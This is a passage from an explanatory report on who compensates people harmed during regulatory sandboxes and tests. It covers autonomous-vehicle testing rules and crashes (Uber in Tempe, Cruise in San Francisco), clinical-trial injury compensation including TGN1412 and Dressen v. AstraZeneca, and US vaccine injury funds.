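Some critics worry that firms will choose the country with the weakest rules, and that regulators will relax theirs to attract them. There is some evidence for this. The FCA wanted Britain to remain Europe's leading centre for financial technology, and it rejected full compensation partly to keep its sandbox attractive. South Korea is loosening its financial checks to bring start-ups back. The Australian review warned that the country's support for innovation had fallen behind other regulators'.

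In reply, the review says that no country appears to have used a sandbox to lower its licensing standards. This answers only part of the worry, because a country can keep these standards and still give customers less protection during a test.

Australia required no licence and barely supervised its participants, yet it attracted only 103 applications in more than five years, which suggests that light rules alone don't draw many firms. Industry groups complained mainly about the exposure caps and the lack of a route to a licence afterwards, and one called the sandbox a "bridge to nowhere". Only one former participant has obtained a full licence. Firms also usually need permission in the country where their customers live, so those that want to sell in Britain can't avoid strict British rules by testing in Australia.

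Firms in a sandbox sometimes face their toughest competition from firms outside it. In 2019, Korea NFC received an exemption that let people without a registered business accept card payments by smartphone. According to Lee, Boo and Shim, the company paid to meet about ten extra conditions, including transaction limits and identity checks. Larger platforms such as Naver then offered almost the same service without those conditions, arguing that existing law already allowed it. Korea NFC's chief executive called joining the sandbox "a foolish choice".

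## Self-driving cars tested on public roads

Exposure caps like those in financial sandboxes can't limit the harm when a self-driving car being tested hits a stranger. But most governments required drivers to carry liability insurance long before anyone tested such cars, and those that allow road tests have mostly built on that system.

California bans autonomous driving on public roads except under its own rules, so a firm needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can test. The permit gives the firm no defence against an injured person's claim, as a waiver of liability would. Its conditions, set out in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require developers to design driverless test cars to follow traffic law. If a test car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, she can cite the same traffic rule that she would cite against a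 human driver. By contrast, under the SANDBOX Act, an agency could waive the federal rule that a claimant needed.

The DMV considered limiting manufacturers' liability, but in 2017 it dropped wording from General Motors (GM) that, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, would have let manufacturers escape responsibility for crashes. InsuranceNewsNet's *California DMV Heeds Consumer Watchdog Warning on Proposed Robot Car Liability Language* reports that injury lawyers and insurers, who rarely agree, both thought the wording exceeded the department's authority. Insurers had a financial interest, since car insurance may have to pay for losses that manufacturers escape.

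### California's conditions

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026, although some provisions took effect later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They kept the older requirement that a developer prove it can pay for the harm it causes. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reported in May that the Teamsters union had promised to fight the new rules in court.

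To get a testing permit in California, a developer must show that it could pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage. It can do this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's guarantee to pay if the developer does not) or a certificate of self-insurance. The same amount applies to heavy autonomous trucks, which California first allowed to be tested in 2026. This is well above the $750,000 that federal law requires of most interstate freight carriers, but it may not cover a crash in which a loaded truck injures many people.

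The conditions also create evidence by requiring every test car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. The data must be stored in a form that nobody can alter and kept for three years. An adult in California usually has two years to sue over an injury, so the data should still exist when the suit is filed. Someone injured as a child usually has until two years after turning 18, and the developer may have deleted the data by then. The DMV can demand the data, but an injured person normally has to get it through discovery.

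Developers must also give the DMV the full crash reports they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. California has copied the federal reporting requirements of June 2025 into its own rules, so the duty continues even if NHTSA repeals the federal version. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when an autonomous car breaks a traffic law. A claimant who can obtain the notice has a dated record from someone outside the developer.

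The DMV can suspend a permit with 15 days' notice, or immediately if the tests pose an imminent hazard, but this doesn't compensate anyone the tests have already hurt. Under the 2026 rules it can also impose smaller restrictions, such as fewer cars, shorter hours or a safety driver in certain conditions. It may therefore act earlier, because officials could hesitate to shut down a whole test over a moderate problem.

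### Whether $5 million is enough

Most crashes cost far less than $5 million, but some cost more. Suppose a test car paralyses a 30-year-old cyclist, who needs $250,000 of care a year for 40 years. Her care would cost $10 million, ignoring inflation and investment returns. The required $5 million of cover would run out when she was 50, even if none of it went towards her lost earnings.

The developer must also be able to pay $5 million toward "a judgment or judgments", which seems to mean one total for the whole company, whether it tests one car or 500.

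Self-insurance is the weakest way to meet the requirement because the developer does not have to set any money aside. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* lets a developer qualify if audited accounts show a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. Net worth can include test cars and software, which may be worth little once a crash has grounded the fleet. The DMV may not let a developer self-insure if it has an unpaid final judgment from an earlier collision, but this rule applies only after at least one victim has gone unpaid.

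Losses above $5 million fall first on the developer's other assets. A wealthy parent company may choose to help, but the law does not usually require it to pay a subsidiary's debts. If that money falls short, the cyclist would depend on her own health and disability insurance, and perhaps on car insurance that covers her against drivers who can't pay. California has no special fund for people hurt by test cars.

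### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down.

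Arizona had no equivalent of California's permit. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a firm testing with a person in the car didn't have to apply to the state or submit a safety statement. A start-up with only the state's minimum car insurance, which then covered up to $15,000 for one person's death, could apparently have run the same test.

Uber had far more money than that, and ordinary liability law still applied to it. Eleven days after the crash, a lawyer for the family said the matter "has been resolved" (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Neither side disclosed the terms. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Courthouse News, found no sign that the relatives had sued Uber.

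The family settled before most of the evidence was public. Three days after the crash, police had released a 22-second video in which Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness, making the crash look hard to avoid. But the next night, under the same street lighting as at the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, almost 11 seconds' travel at 40 miles an hour. The prosecutor who reviewed the case also concluded that the video probably did not accurately show what happened.

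The NTSB's full report, published in late 2019, would have helped the family's lawyers much more. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. Over about ten months before the crash, the company had caught 18 of its safety drivers breaking its phone rules, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez. A jury could easily have concluded that Uber knew its safety drivers got distracted and did too little about it.

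Uber could have argued that Herzberg was partly to blame, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and a blood test suggested that methamphetamine had impaired her. Arizona reduces an award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, and each defendant usually pays only for its own share. If a jury had put the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 40% of the blame to Herzberg, 10% to the state and 50% to Uber, Uber would have owed $5 million. The family avoided that dispute by settling quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether the amount was fair.

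Herzberg's husband and daughter also claimed $10 million from the city of Tempe over a brick path across the median, which they said encouraged people to cross at a dangerous place, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In a second $10 million claim, they accused Arizona of negligent oversight and quoted the governor's boast to Uber that California had "put the brakes on innovation" but he would not, according to Phoenix New Times' *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*. KTAR's *Family of woman hit, killed by self-driving Uber sues Tempe, state* reports that they sued both on the first anniversary of the death.

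There is no well-known report of Arizona or Tempe paying, and suits against public bodies face special obstacles. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff had told Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone. The NTSB later listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. The known consequences for the state and the city were small. Tempe replaced the path with plants, and the state had to defend its policy. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Uber had already stopped them.

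The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about criminal charges against the company to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

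### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour as it pulled over. The Los Angeles Times' *Woman gets millions after getting dragged by self-driving taxi in San Francisco* (2024) describes "multiple traumatic injuries". California had let Cruise charge for rides around the clock since August, so this was an early commercial service as well as an experiment.

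Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to anonymous sources. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) dates the deal to early 2024, a few months after the crash. Fortune (2024) separately confirmed the amount. The share insurers paid is not public. A developer with $5 million of insurance and no other money could have paid her only 42 to 63% of the settlement.

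She had a better chance of being compensated because the second vehicle belonged to a company with a rich parent, whereas a hit-and-run driver may never pay anything. In California, a defendant who shares responsibility for an injury may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a woman in her position had $4 million of economic losses and $6 million for pain and suffering, and a jury put 40% of the blame on the taxi company. The company would owe $6.4 million. The missing driver would owe the other $3.6 million, which she would probably never collect.

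The dragging mattered most to Cruise's liability. The company could argue that no driver would have avoided a person thrown in front of the car, but it could hardly argue that a driver would also have driven off with her underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, alleged that Cruise had covered up the dragging for more than two weeks. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later published its outside lawyers' report on the crash, so the public learned the main facts within four months, compared with about 20 months in Tempe.

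The 2026 rules would not guarantee a recording of the dragging either, because they only require developers to store data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterward. Cruise did have footage, and the DMV can ask for more than the minimum. But California could close the gap cheaply by also requiring data from the minute or two after each crash.

The commission's accusation initially raised the prospect of a fine of about $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2023), but the final figure was much smaller. Federal penalties followed, including one from the Justice Department investigation that Liedtke (2024), in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*, reported:

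| Payment by Cruise | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, early 2024 | $8 million to $12 million, as reported | The injured woman |
| Utilities commission penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 | California |
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports, September 2024 | $1.5 million | US government |
| Criminal fine for a false report, November 2024 | $500,000 | US government |

The penalties were for what Cruise told regulators, and none of the money went to the injured woman. The regulators paid for their investigations but paid nothing towards her injuries.

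Losing its permits hurt Cruise more than the fines did. Cruise grounded its whole US fleet, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The threat of suspension gives other firms a strong reason to be careful. But it can leave victims of smaller developers unpaid, because a suspension cuts off the firm's income and scares away investors when it needs money to pay a claim. Insurance bought before the crash avoids this problem.

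### Britain's insurer-first rule

In both American cases, the company involved could afford to settle. In Britain, compensation depends less on the developer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer.

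This leaves the technical dispute to two companies. Suppose a driverless taxi in Leeds breaks a pedestrian's hip because of a faulty sensor. Her lawyer does not need to know which firm made the sensor or what the software did with its signal. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its other customers' premiums. British motor insurance has no upper limit for injuries, so her claim cannot exceed the cover, as it could with a $5 million policy. Any carelessness on her part still reduces her compensation.

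The Act would also have suited the San Francisco crash because it covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly caused and treats two connected collisions as one accident. For the hit-and-run driver's share, Britain has the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund and which pays people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers.

However, the rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, at first by listing them and, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by authorising them. This can exclude a prototype, which may be on the road because its developer can't yet show that it is safe enough. The vehicle must also be driving itself without needing a person to monitor it. Uber's test in Tempe would not have met this condition, since Vasquez's job was to watch the road.

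The 2024 Act also created permits for automated passenger services, which exempt a service from the usual taxi and bus licensing rules. They are available for both trials and finished vehicles. In June 2025 the government said that small pilots with no safety driver could start in spring 2026, before the full authorisation system planned for 2027. A permit to carry passengers does not by itself bring a vehicle under the insurer-first rule, so anyone hurt by a pilot vehicle needs to know whether the government has also listed or authorised it.

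If it has not, she must show that the safety driver, the operator or the developer was at fault, or that the vehicle was a defective product. She is still much better off than most people hurt by an AI trial, because motor insurance remains compulsory and an insurer generally has to pay a judgment against the person it insured. But she has to win that judgment first, and the evidence may be as technical as it was in Tempe. Extending the insurer-first rule to every permitted pilot would remove the need to win a judgment first, at little cost to the government.

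Insurers would be covering vehicles nobody has yet found to be safe. If they object, they can refuse a policy, charge more for it or insist on a safety driver. An insurer that expects to pay first also has good reason to demand the developer's crash data before covering a trial, though it may still struggle to judge the software.

### Federal exemptions for cars without a steering wheel

American federal law mainly regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states regulate how people use them. Several federal safety standards assume a human driver, for example by requiring a foot brake. A developer building a car without pedals or a steering wheel therefore needs a federal exemption as well as any state permit.

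There are several kinds of exemption from federal vehicle safety standards. An established manufacturer may test vehicles that do not meet the standards on public roads if it agrees not to sell them. NHTSA can also exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations. In 2025 it opened that programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to American-built ones, and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received the first exemption under the expanded programme. A third kind of exemption allows sales, traditionally of no more than 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. A 2026 House bill proposed raising that limit to 90,000.

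None of these exemptions changes who is liable. Federal law has long allowed a manufacturer to be held liable under state law even when its car meets every safety standard, and a car excused from a standard should not get better treatment. An exemption does weaken some arguments for liability, as the SANDBOX Act's waivers would. A passenger whose driverless car fails to stop can't argue that the missing brake pedal broke a federal rule. She would have to show that a careful designer would have given her some other way to stop the car.

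In California, a developer that applies to test an exempt vehicle without a driver must describe how the vehicle materially departs from the federal standards, give the DMV a copy of the exemption, and meet the state's $5 million insurance requirement. The federal exemption therefore removes a design rule but leaves the state's insurance rule in place, which protects bystanders better than a general AI sandbox with no insurance rule.

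### Why crashes are easier to compensate than other AI harms

A person hit by a test car usually knows straight away that something has hurt her. The car has a number plate and a registered owner, police often attend, and doctors record the injuries the same day. When an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant may not know she has been harmed and may have no such evidence. The Utah patient with a stomach bleed would know she was ill, but would still have to connect the bleed to a prescription that software had renewed weeks earlier.

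Motor insurers have also been compensating third parties for about a century. They know how to value injuries such as a broken leg, and the law already requires someone to insure a car before it is driven. A government that permits road tests can therefore raise the minimum cover or require the insurer to pay the victim first. For tests of an AI adviser, it has to create a duty to insure, and companies may not be willing to sell the policy.

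Self-driving cars record far more data than ordinary cars. Investigators in Tempe could reconstruct where Herzberg was more than five seconds before the impact. Both crashes also show this evidence's weaknesses: the developer holds it, and the first version the public sees may be misleading. Recording requirements help claimants most when they, and not only the regulator, can get a complete copy of the data early.

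Motor insurance is less suited to mistakes that many cars make at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will face in a year. Cars running the same software share its faults. If a bad update caused ten crashes in one night, each with a $1 million injury, a developer with only the $5 million that California requires could pay each victim $500,000.

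## Injuries in clinical trials

Compensation rules in medicine developed around the healthy volunteers and patients who agree to take a drug before anyone knows whether it is safe, whereas motor insurance mainly protects people who never agreed to a road test.

A company normally can't supply a medicine until a regulator approves it, and the regulator can't approve it without evidence from people who have taken it. Clinical trial law therefore allows an exemption for testing. In the United States, an "investigational new drug" application lets a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, ship an unapproved drug to the doctors testing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires each trial to pass a scientific and an ethical review and puts participants' safety and dignity above all other interests.

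Participants must also normally give informed consent, which means agreeing freely after learning everything relevant to the decision. Consent makes it lawful to give someone a risky drug, but does not settle who pays if the drug harms them. A negligence claim often won't help, because trials exist partly to find effects that nobody could predict, and so even a carefully run trial can injure people.

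### What sponsors must provide

Article 76 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent. The cover must be "appropriate to the nature and the extent of the risk", but the regulation sets no amount. Ordinary liability rules still apply.

Germany's Medicines Act goes further by requiring insurance that pays even when nobody else is liable, with at least €500,000 available for each participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work. According to the German Insurance Association, GDV, an injured participant can claim directly against the insurer, so compensation doesn't depend on the sponsor staying in business. *Fünf provozierende Fragen nebst Antworten und einem Fazit* (Swik, 2015) mentions a policy exclusion for genetic damage and a cut-off ten years after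 the trial, which could leave a slow-growing cancer uncovered. Austria also requires no-fault insurance, but excludes only genetic changes to reproductive cells, according to JUSLINE's *§ 40 AMG Verschuldensunabhängige Versicherung*.

Britain's 2004 trial regulations required cover for the legal liability of the sponsor and the investigator, but this cover pays only if one of them is liable. No-fault compensation comes mainly from drug companies' own promises to pay. Under guidelines from their trade association, the ABPI, sponsors should compensate patients for injuries that a trial drug probably caused, but the guidelines do not by themselves create a legal duty. *Insurance and compensation in the event of injury*, a separate ABPI document, covers Phase I trials, the first tests in people, in which volunteers should get a binding promise of compensation. A National Health Service trust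 that sponsors its own trial generally can't make such a promise, so a patient's protection depends on who sponsors the trial.

For studies that involve more than minimal risk, US federal rules generally require only that the consent form state whether compensation and medical treatment are available for injuries. The form may state that there is no compensation, but it may not make participants give up their right to sue for negligence.

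| Place | What the sponsor must provide | Must the participant prove fault? | Minimum amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Cover under a national system | Depends on the country | None stated; must suit the risk |
| Germany | Insurance | No | €500,000 per person for death or permanent incapacity |
| Britain | Cover for legal liability; many companies also promise no-fault payment | Only if no such promise applies | None in statute |
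| United States | A statement of whether compensation exists | Usually | None |
| India | Medical care and a payment set by formula | No | Set by the formula |

India's New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 are the most precise about money. If a trial causes a participant's death, the sponsor owes the family

$$\frac{B \times F \times R}{99.37}$$

where *B* is 800,000 rupees, *F* is a factor for age and *R* a factor for health. *F* falls from 228.54 for someone aged 16 or under to 99.37 from the age of 65. *R* ranges from 0.5 for a patient with six months or less to live, to 4 for a healthy volunteer.

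For a healthy 30-year-old, *F* is 207.98, so the family receives 800,000 × 207.98 × 4 ÷ 99.37, or about 6.7 million rupees. The family of a terminally ill 30-year-old receives an eighth of that, about 840,000. The payment for permanent disability is 90% of the death payment multiplied by the percentage of disability. A healthy 30-year-old left 50% disabled would get about 3 million rupees.

Under the formula, families don't have to argue over how much compensation a death warrants, although they may still have to argue about whether the trial caused it. The formula doesn't account for earnings, so a surgeon's family and a labourer's family receive the same amount.

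### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat diseases such as leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. TeGenero, a small German company, had developed the drug, and Parexel, an American firm that runs trials for drug companies, ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The volunteers were paid £2,000 each, according to 4NI's *Drug trial victims offered £5,000*.

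Six men received the drug and two a placebo. Within an hour, the first of the six had severe headaches, vomiting and fever. By the next day all six were in intensive care, and they then suffered multiple organ failure, according to Leigh Day, a law firm that represented several of them. The drug had set off a "cytokine storm", an extreme immune reaction. *UK clinical trial disaster* reported that five were home by May and the sixth was still in hospital at the end of that month.

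Causation was unusually clear, since everyone who got TeGenero's drug fell ill and neither man on the placebo did. Fault was much less clear, because regulators blamed "an unexpected biological effect", according to PharmaTimes' *TeGenero sinks into bankruptcy*. That finding would have helped the company defend a negligence claim.

TeGenero reportedly had £2 million of insurance for the trial, or about £333,000 for each injured man. The German minimum for six people was similar, at €3 million, or roughly £2.1 million at the exchange rate of the time. Doctors had warned some of the young men that they faced a higher risk of cancer and autoimmune disease, so either amount could prove too small.

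The company first offered four men £5,000 each if they accepted a "no-fault" procedure. BBC News' *Drug trial victims given £10,000* later reported that insurers had paid the four £10,000 each without conditions. Pharmafile's *Company behind Northwick Park trial files for insolvency* instead reported that all six accepted £10,000 and agreed not to sue TeGenero.

TeGenero filed for insolvency that July, saying the reactions had made it impossible to attract investment. Ann Alexander, a lawyer for the two worst-affected men, was surprised that it filed "before the compensation claims were even considered", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Northwick Park Trial insolvency*. Unlike Cruise, TeGenero had no rich parent company, and its main asset was the drug that had hurt the men.

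The insurance outlasted the company but paid slowly. A year after the trial, the policy had paid the men only £10,000 each, according to The Pharma Letter's *TGN 1412 victims' lawyers hold talks with Parexel*. Their lawyers also pursued Parexel, hoping for more than the £2 million. PharmaTimes' *Window is open for compensation in TGN1412 case* explains that the negligence claim centred on how Parexel's staff had handled the reactions, because the trial dossier had indicated that a cytokine storm was a real possibility. Parexel denied that any shortcoming on its part had contributed to the injuries. Leigh Day describes the compensation claim as successful, but the amount is not public.

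The British regulator also found that Parexel had failed to ensure that TeGenero had proper insurance for the volunteers, according to *Parexel Drug Trial Had Shortfalls, U.K. Investigation Says*. In Germany, an ethics committee checks the insurance policy before a trial begins. A year after the disaster, the insurance magazine Post reported that Britain might make no-fault cover compulsory, but the country never did.

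### Brianne Dressen's consent form

Participants who were promised compensation can also go unpaid when the sponsor is rich. In November 2020, Brianne Dressen received AstraZeneca's experimental COVID-19 vaccine in an American trial. In the consent form, the company promised to pay reasonable medical costs for injuries the vaccine caused and said it had insurance to cover them. It also warned her that a federal order might limit her right to sue. She suffered debilitating injuries, AstraZeneca rejected her request for compensation, and she sued for breach of contract.

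AstraZeneca relied on the PREP Act, which protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits in a declared health emergency. A trial judge ruled in 2024 that the Act did not protect a company that broke a contract. The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling on 23 July 2026 in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*.

The appeals court's main reason was that the Act bars "all claims for loss" caused by a covered vaccine, whatever their legal label. Dressen argued that the broken promise had caused her loss. The judges answered that an event can have several causes, and that without the injection she would have had nothing to claim. They also feared that injured people could otherwise easily recast ordinary injury suits as contract claims.

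The trial judge had worried that companies could now make empty promises to volunteers and might not even have to pay the $125 they had offered for each visit. The appeals court acknowledged that the immunity might be bad policy but considered that a matter for Congress.

Dressen can now win only if AstraZeneca waived this immunity. The trial court must decide whether a company can waive it and, if so, whether AstraZeneca did. Dressen can argue that a promise to pay for vaccine injuries made little sense unless the company meant to be bound by it. AstraZeneca can point to the warning in the same form. No ruling on this has been widely reported since July. Dressen's other possible source of money is a federal fund for serious injuries from emergency medical products.

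A legislature that bars lawsuits over AI trials could accidentally create the same problem. It could avoid this by adding a sentence to the law that preserves any written promise to participants.

### The case for paying, and objections to it

The moral argument for compensation starts from the uneven way a trial distributes benefits and harms. Future patients benefit from the knowledge and the sponsor may gain a product, while a few participants bear nearly all the physical harm. If one person in a trial of 1,000 suffers an injury that costs £1 million, sharing the cost would take £1,000 per participant, but without compensation the injured person bears all of it. Since 2013 the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, has required compensation and treatment for people harmed by research.

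Volunteers, who often receive a fee, can fully understand and accept a trial's risks without agreeing to pay the hospital bill if they are injured. The men given TGN1412 are unlikely to have factored in the reactions it caused when they accepted £2,000, since TeGenero itself called those reactions unforeseeable. One volunteer said he was pressured to sign the consent form within 10 to 15 minutes, according to FDAnews' *TeGenero files for bankruptcy after catastrophic clinical trial*.

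The argument for compensation is weaker when a test produces little public knowledge. Doctronic's patients in Utah pay $4 for a convenient prescription and seem closer to customers than to research volunteers. The case for compensating them rests more on the firm's profit from the test and on how hard it is for patients to judge the software.

Cost is a more practical objection. The European Commission (2012) reported that insurance fees for industry sponsors had risen by 800% since the EU's earlier trial law took effect. How much this matters depends on the original premium and the trial's budget. If a premium rose ninefold, from €2,000 to €18,000, the extra €16,000 would be 0.3% of the budget for a €5 million drug trial and 16% for a €100,000 university study. EU law therefore does not require low-risk trials to buy extra cover if an existing compensation system covers participants. This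 seems better than leaving people in risky trials uninsured.

Deciding which injuries a trial caused is much harder when the participants were already ill. Suppose 100 heart patients take a new drug and 15 die, while 10 die in a similar group of 100 who don't take it. The drug probably killed about five people, but nobody can tell which five. Each of the 15 families can show only a one-in-three chance that the drug was responsible. If a court requires a probability above one half, all of them lose. If 21 patients had died, the chance would be 11 in 21, and all 21 families could win, including the ten or so whose relatives would have died anyway.

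Paying each of the 15 families a third of its loss would cost the sponsor the same as paying five in full. Courts generally don't do this, but a compensation scheme could. English law sometimes lets a claimant succeed by showing that the defendant made a "material contribution" to an injury with several causes. According to 1COR's *John Whitting KC and Emma-Louise Fenelon in landmark drug trial settlement* (2025), both sides faced this issue in a patient's claim under the ABPI scheme, which ended in a confidential settlement that the High Court approved in April 2025. The patient didn't have to prove fault, but there was still a very complex dispute over how the drug and the disease had interacted.

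The concern that money tempts people into dangerous research is reasonable for large participation fees, which volunteers collect whether or not anything goes wrong. It applies less to compensation, which they get only if they are hurt. Few people would risk organ failure for a payment that at best covers their losses. Britain's financial regulator feared that customers with guaranteed refunds would behave recklessly, but that fear is less relevant to clinical trials because money can replace an investor's losses but not a volunteer's fingers. A promise of compensation that later proves unenforceable seems a worse inducement, since it may persuade people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

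### Bystanders and trials of medical AI

Trial insurance rarely covers third parties. In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending Article 76 to damage that a trial causes to third parties or the environment. GDV objected that the German no-fault policy "only works for a known group of people". It also feared that third-party claims could use up money meant for participants, and said it knew of no trial that had harmed a third party. The proposal was part of a wider reform of EU medicines law. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the reform takes effect on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. It is unclear whether the adopted reform includes the extension.

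GDV's objection is reasonable for most drug trials, because a drug usually affects only the person who takes it. It is much less persuasive for a delivery robot or a driverless car, which is at least as likely to hurt a third party as a participant. Britain's rule that insurers pay first for harm caused by automated vehicles shows that no-fault cover for third parties is possible. GDV's fallback proposal of separate policies for participants and third parties would at least stop the two groups from competing for the same money.

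The moral case for compensation is stronger for a bystander than for a volunteer, because the bystander received no warning, fee or chance to refuse, and may gain nothing from the test. But a volunteer has practical advantages in making a claim, since the sponsor knows her name, doctors have usually recorded her health beforehand, and somebody is watching for side effects. A bystander may have to find out for herself that a trial was taking place.

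Medical AI already falls partly under these older rules. In the EU, software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment usually counts as a medical device. Article 69 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the same kind of compensation system for device trials as Article 76 does for medicine trials. A start-up testing diagnostic software on patients in a formal device study must therefore have cover for injuries to them, while one testing recruitment software under the AI Act does not have to have any cover.

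The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would provide for guidelines on AI in clinical trials of medicines. It would also allow regulatory sandboxes for trials that current law makes impossible or inappropriate, according to the Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026). The proposal keeps the general duty to compensate participants but does not extend it to bystanders. Member states were still discussing the trial provisions in July 2026, according to a Council agenda.

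A hospital trial can also harm patients who never joined it. Suppose an emergency department tests an AI system that decides how urgently to treat patients who have agreed to take part. The system wrongly moves one of them up the queue, and a woman outside the trial waits two hours longer with a ruptured appendix as a result. The trial's insurance would cover the participant if the system had harmed him, but the woman would have to show that the hospital or the developer was careless. She may not even learn that the system caused her delay.

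## Vaccine injury funds and the proposal to copy them for AI trials

A no-fault fund could pay the woman with the ruptured appendix without making her prove that anyone was careless. The United States has two such funds, one for routine vaccines and one for medical products used in emergencies. About half of the claims decided under the first have succeeded, compared with fewer than 2% under the second. Ha-Chi Tran proposes a similar fund for people hurt in AI sandboxes, so it matters which one a government copies.

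### The fund for routine vaccines

In the early 1980s, American families filed a surge of lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. By 1984 only one US manufacturer still made it, according to Tran. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which pays injured people and protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Manufacturers finance it through a tax of 75 cents a dose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025).

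An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, generally within three years of her first symptom. Her injury must have lasted more than six months or required both a hospital stay and surgery. Government medical staff review her records, and the health department says whether it contests the claim. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, then decides whether she is entitled to compensation and how much.

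The Vaccine Injury Table makes causation easier to prove. For each vaccine, it lists certain injuries and the period in which the first symptom must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), this requires a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between the injection and the illness.

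The fund covers lost earnings and the medical costs that insurance doesn't pay. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised these amounts, and inflation has cut their value by more than half since the programme opened in 1988. The fund pays reasonable lawyers' fees, usually even when the claim fails, and lawyers may not take a share of the award. A person with a moderate injury can therefore find a lawyer more easily than the motorist in the SANDBOX Act example.

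The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the health department, helps run both funds. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026. Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 led to compensation. Claimants have received about $5.0 billion, and lawyers' fees and costs have added $650 million.

Claimants now do better than the overall success rate suggests. That rate includes thousands of failed petitions alleging that vaccines cause autism, for which the programme found no credible evidence. In the 2025 fiscal year, 80% of decided claims succeeded, and the average award was about $138,000. But lawyers' fees and costs came to $45 for every $100 claimants received, so even a no-fault system can have high legal costs.

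The program is also slow. Congress wanted special masters to decide within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. A claimant may sue the manufacturer if she withdraws after 240 days or rejects the final judgment. One lawyer filed and withdrew about 320 petitions, many of them so that clients could sue over Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus. The right to sue is limited, however, because manufacturers aren't liable for the unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine with proper warnings.

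### The fund for emergency products

The PREP Act of 2005, which AstraZeneca used against Brianne Dressen, lets the health secretary grant immunity from lawsuits over products used in a public health emergency. The immunity covers manufacturers, distributors and health workers, except for wilful misconduct. For COVID-19 vaccines, it lasts until the end of 2029. Injured people can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP).

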